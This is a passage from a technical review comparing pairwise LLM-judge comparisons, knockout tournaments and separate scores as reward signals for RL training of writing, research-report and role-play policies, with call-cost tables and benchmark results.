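With n responses, the anchor method needs fewer calls than the group method only if there are fewer than (n − 1)/2 anchors. For 16 responses the limit is 7.5, so seven anchors save eight calls and eight anchors add eight. In the main experiment, with eight responses and eight anchors, the anchor method needed 64 calls per prompt and the group method needed 28. But *RRC* presents anchors as the more efficient option, and reports 10.6 hours of training with them and 13.2 without. Writing the anchors in advance can't explain the shorter training time, because it doesn't reduce the number of comparisons.

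Knockout tournaments reduce the number of comparisons more reliably. *ArenaRL* generates one response by greedy decoding, and the judge first compares all the others with it. These results seed a knockout that pairs the strongest response with the weakest, so that two good responses are less likely to meet early. A response's reward depends on its final rank. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead draws the matches at random, repeats the whole tournament several times and adds up each response's wins.

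| Method for 16 responses | Calls, one order | Calls, both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 16 | – |
| Seeded knockout | 30 | 60 |
| Three random knockouts | 45 | 90 |
| Seven anchors | 112 | 224 |
| All pairs | 120 | 240 |
| Eight anchors | 128 | 256 |

A seeded knockout tournament can work almost as well as comparing every pair of responses. Zhang and colleagues tested both on a travel-planning task with eight responses per prompt, where the knockout needs half as many comparisons. The policy trained using all pairs beat a reference model's plans 32.9% of the time, and the one trained using the seeded knockout beat them 32.5% of the time. A knockout without seeding but with a second chance for losers reached 30.2%, and ranking responses only by their comparison with the greedy response reached 27.8%. The starting policy won 16.4% of the time.

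The number of calls understates the compute that comparisons need, because each comparison prompt contains two responses. When Yang and colleagues trained a policy to write research reports, replacing scores with comparisons of all pairs multiplied the calls by 3.5 but raised training time from 11.5 hours to 88.6. A fairer test would give both formats the same budget. The 120 calls needed to compare 16 responses would be enough to grade each response seven times, and averaging those grades would remove many ties. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tried this.

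### Research reports and open-ended writing

Apart from that difference in budget, *Tournament-GRPO* comes close to a direct test of scores against comparisons. Its policies used the same starting model, judge, rubrics and number of responses per prompt (eight), but differed in how the judge's verdicts became rewards. The table gives scores on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of long research reports, after one and two passes through the training data. The untrained policy scored 32.13.

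| Reward | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| Combined rubric scores | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| Rubric scores, each rescaled separately (GDPO) | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Wins over all pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Best of ten tournament settings | 52.28 | 55.09 |

Rewards built from comparisons performed best after one pass. After two passes, scores worked as well as wins over all pairs, provided that the algorithm rescaled the scores for each criterion before combining them. The overall score did far worse, so the handling of scores mattered more than the choice between rescaled scores and wins over all pairs.

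The tournaments' lead is less certain. Each figure comes from a single run, and the last row shows the best of ten settings, which ranged from 41.17 to 52.28 after one pass. With groups of four, holding the tournament two or four times gave about 50, but three times gave 42.60. Nothing about the method would explain that dip, so chance differences between runs may be large. After two passes, six of the ten settings still beat every other method. The judge that supplied the rewards also graded the reports, which may have favored policies that had learned its preferences.

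Zhang and colleagues report a larger advantage for comparisons in creative and professional writing. Their knockout-trained policy averaged 80.30 on three benchmarks, compared with 73.60 for GRPO using scores from the same judge and 72.17 for the starting policy. The judge received only the final answer when scoring but also received the reasoning when comparing, so the two methods differed in information as well as format.

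*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons for stories and greetings because an 8 out of 10 has no clear meaning without something to compare it with. Wei and colleagues also expect comparisons to discourage needless length, although Tripathi and colleagues found that surface features swayed comparisons more easily than scores. The judge compares each response with a randomly chosen response to the same prompt, and the reward is 2 for a win and −2 for a loss. This needs only one judge call per response, but the reward is noisy. For example, the third best of six responses beats a random opponent 60% of the time, so its average reward is 0.4, but any single reward is 2 or −2. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's score on WritingBench from 77.11 to 82.42. However, the reward also penalized unsuitable lengths and planning, and Wei and colleagues did not train another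 policy on scores to test whether comparisons worked better.

Another way to save calls is to exploit position bias. *Writing-RL* (2025) compares each response with a high-quality reference and always puts the policy's response second, because judges tend to favor the first. This halves the calls, and the team considers the handicap useful pressure on the policy. Since every response has the same handicap, much of the bias cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. But if the judge strongly favored the first position, nearly every response would lose and the policy would have little to learn from.

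### Role-play

Playing a character well is partly a matter of taste, so Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) use comparisons instead of scores in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*. They split the responses to a prompt into random pairs and have the judge compare each pair in both orders. If the verdict depends on the order, they leave both responses out of the update. Shorter winning responses get a higher reward, and a separate reward encourages responses that differ from one another. Comparing 16 responses this way would take 16 judge calls, the same number as scoring each one separately.

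With a 3-billion-parameter policy, the full method scored 4.99 for staying in character and 4.93 for knowledge of the role, while GRPO with scores got 4.88 and 4.79. Both methods lowered general response quality, from 3.11 before training to 2.60 with comparisons and 2.51 with scores.

Cao and colleagues also replaced the comparisons with scores while keeping the diversity reward, and the rating for staying in character fell to 4.22. This drop exaggerates the value of comparisons, because the diversity reward then dominated training and the responses became extremely varied. It is fairer to remove the diversity reward and then compare the result with ordinary GRPO, which uses scores. Comparisons alone earned a rating of 4.97, only 0.09 higher than ordinary GRPO.

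### Accurate judges that train worse policies

The case for comparisons assumes that a judge that picks winners more accurately will train a better policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, using judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to compare stories during online DPO. At every size, judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories than judges that answered immediately. Yet the judges that answered immediately trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. For some reasoning judges, an earlier checkpoint also trained a better policy than the final one, even though the final one was more accurate.

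This finding conflicts with the experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which reasoning judges trained better policies. Raychev and colleagues used different training methods for their two kinds of judge, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference in their results. They also rated the policies with a larger judge that answers immediately, which may share preferences with the smaller judges of that kind. A limited check with a different evaluator was inconclusive.
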